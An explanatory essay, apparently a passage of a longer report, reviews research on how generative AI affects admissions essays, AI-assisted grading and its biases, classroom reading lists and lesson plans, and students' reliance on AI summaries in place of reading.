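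A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who applied, but three controlled experiments also linked AI use to this pattern. Another version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, adds that the applications went to four US universities and that the shifts were particularly large among racial and linguistic minorities.

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to one selective US university and found that features of surface style, such as range of vocabulary and word length, became more alike across applicants. This doesn't contradict Moon and colleagues' findings, because every essay can use more varied words while the differences between applicants shrink. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI similarly raised the Indian participants' range of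 vocabulary to the Americans' level.

The changes were largest among rejected applicants and those whose application fee the university had waived because of financial need. Some of this could make admissions fairer, since a chatbot may replace the essay coaches that richer families can pay for. But heavier AI use was associated with a larger drop in the predicted chance of admission for poorer applicants than for richer ones, so sounding more like other applicants does not appear to have helped them get in.

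*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites earlier research that found human essays added roughly two to eight times more to the variety of a collection than GPT-4's did. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when students write their own drafts and ask AI for corrections.

### How people and software mark AI-assisted writing

Teachers and admissions officers can also affect how students write by rewarding some styles over others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. According to the detector GPTZero, 56% of the 2025 applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited this. Essay quality had risen since ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity. But in the two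 years before 2025, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other differences between applicants.

Isley and colleagues also asked five admissions officers to rate essays and guess which ones AI had written. The officers guessed better than chance but made many mistakes. Among essays of similar measured quality, they rated those they thought very likely to be AI-written about half a point lower, on a six-point scale, than those they thought very likely to be human-written. Once the researchers accounted for the officers' suspicions, whether the detector attributed an essay to AI made no measurable difference to its rating. A student whose prose resembles a chatbot's could therefore lose marks without having used one.

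AI markers, by contrast, seem to favour AI-generated and predictable text. Inoshita and colleagues cite research in which automated graders rated GPT-generated text more favourably than human writing, and a study in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to text that was easier for a language model to predict. Such a marker could give an essay with unusual word choices a lower score than an equally good conventional one. Students who learned this from their marks would have a reason to write more conventionally, even if they never used AI themselves.

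An AI marker can agree well with human markers overall and still have such a bias. In another study that Inoshita and colleagues cite, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for marking gave the same mark as people in 78.3% of cases, but tended to overrate weaker essays. This research concerns general quality, style and authorship, and much of it used older models. It doesn't show whether an AI marker would prefer a formalist essay on *Jane Eyre* to a postcolonial one.

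### Reading lists, lesson plans and class discussion

When a teacher asks a chatbot for a reading list, the answer can affect a whole class. A default list may be mostly American and British, as the lists in Toro Isaza and Kopp's audit were. But even that list might add some variety at a school that has taught the same six novels for twenty years. If thousands of schools used such lists, each could end up with a more varied syllabus that is also more like other schools'.

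Lesson plans affect how students interpret a book because they determine which questions students practise answering. If a plan for Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* asked only about the hero's tragic flaw, students would learn to read the novel as a tragedy of character and might never discuss the missionaries and colonial officials who transform his village. This is a reasonable worry because models often give familiar interpretations in tests, but a teacher can add a question before the class sees the plan.

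Teachers can also start a discussion by giving students an AI model's answer to disagree with. In a teaching example that Hershcovich and colleagues describe, students labelled the sentiment of texts, compared their labels with a model's and discussed why they differed. This led them to examine the narrator's perspective and the context. The example doesn't show whether the students' readings became more or less alike.

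The writing experiments offer only indirect evidence about that. Doshi and Hauser found that people with access to AI wrote stories that were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas, so an interpretation that students see first might influence them similarly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people's work remained more alike even after they lost access to AI. But borrowing a plot is different from deciding what a poem means, and an adult paid to write eight sentences has less reason to resist a suggestion than a student who cares about the poem.

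Teachers could test whether AI interpretations narrow students' reading of a poem or their taste in poetry. Half of the students in several classes would read a poem with an AI interpretation, and the other half would read only the poem. A week later, everyone would write an explanation of the poem by hand and choose another one to read from a long list. If the students given the AI interpretation wrote less varied explanations but chose just as wide a range of poems, AI would have narrowed their interpretations of that poem but not their taste.

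### Summaries in place of reading

In *Reader Bot*, Naomi Baron asks how far people's willingness to read for themselves might shrink as AI gets better at doing it for them. Marx (2026) notes in *Bots Put the Kibosh on Books*, an editorial in the online magazine The Arts Fuse, that Baron often hedges her conclusions because research on the subject is only beginning. Marx fears that people who rely on summaries will give up the practice that teaches them to think and feel.

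The evidence in the editorial is suggestive at best. It cites a Microsoft study in which office workers reported that their jobs required much less critical thinking when they used AI, but these were adults describing their own work, not students reading novels. It also quotes a newspaper report that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, links a sharp decline in high-school students' reading skills to AI tools and social media. The report doesn't show how much of the decline is due to AI.

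Students could read a summary instead of the assigned book long before chatbots existed. CliffsNotes, a series of American study guides, dates from 1958. But printed guides mostly cover books that many schools teach, while a chatbot will attempt a summary of almost anything. Assigning a little-known novel therefore no longer prevents students from using a summary, although the summary may be less reliable.

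Summaries also make variety harder to measure. A student who reads summaries of ten novels instead of two whole books encounters more authors and more countries, so their education would seem broader if judged by the number of titles. But the student would have had no practice following a difficult narrator for 300 pages, and little basis for saying which of the ten writers they liked.

What students learn also depends on the kind of help they ask for. Kumar and colleagues cite mathematics research in which explanations and feedback from language models could help people solve later problems, but poorly guided access could encourage them to look for answers and harm later learning. In their own mathematics experiment, people who had practised with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions later got about 59% of test questions right without AI, compared with about 42% for those who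 had practised without any help. If the same holds for literature, asking a chatbot to explain an old word in *Macbeth* is more promising than asking it to summarize the play. But doing well in a test on *Macbeth* doesn't mean a student has developed a taste for plays.
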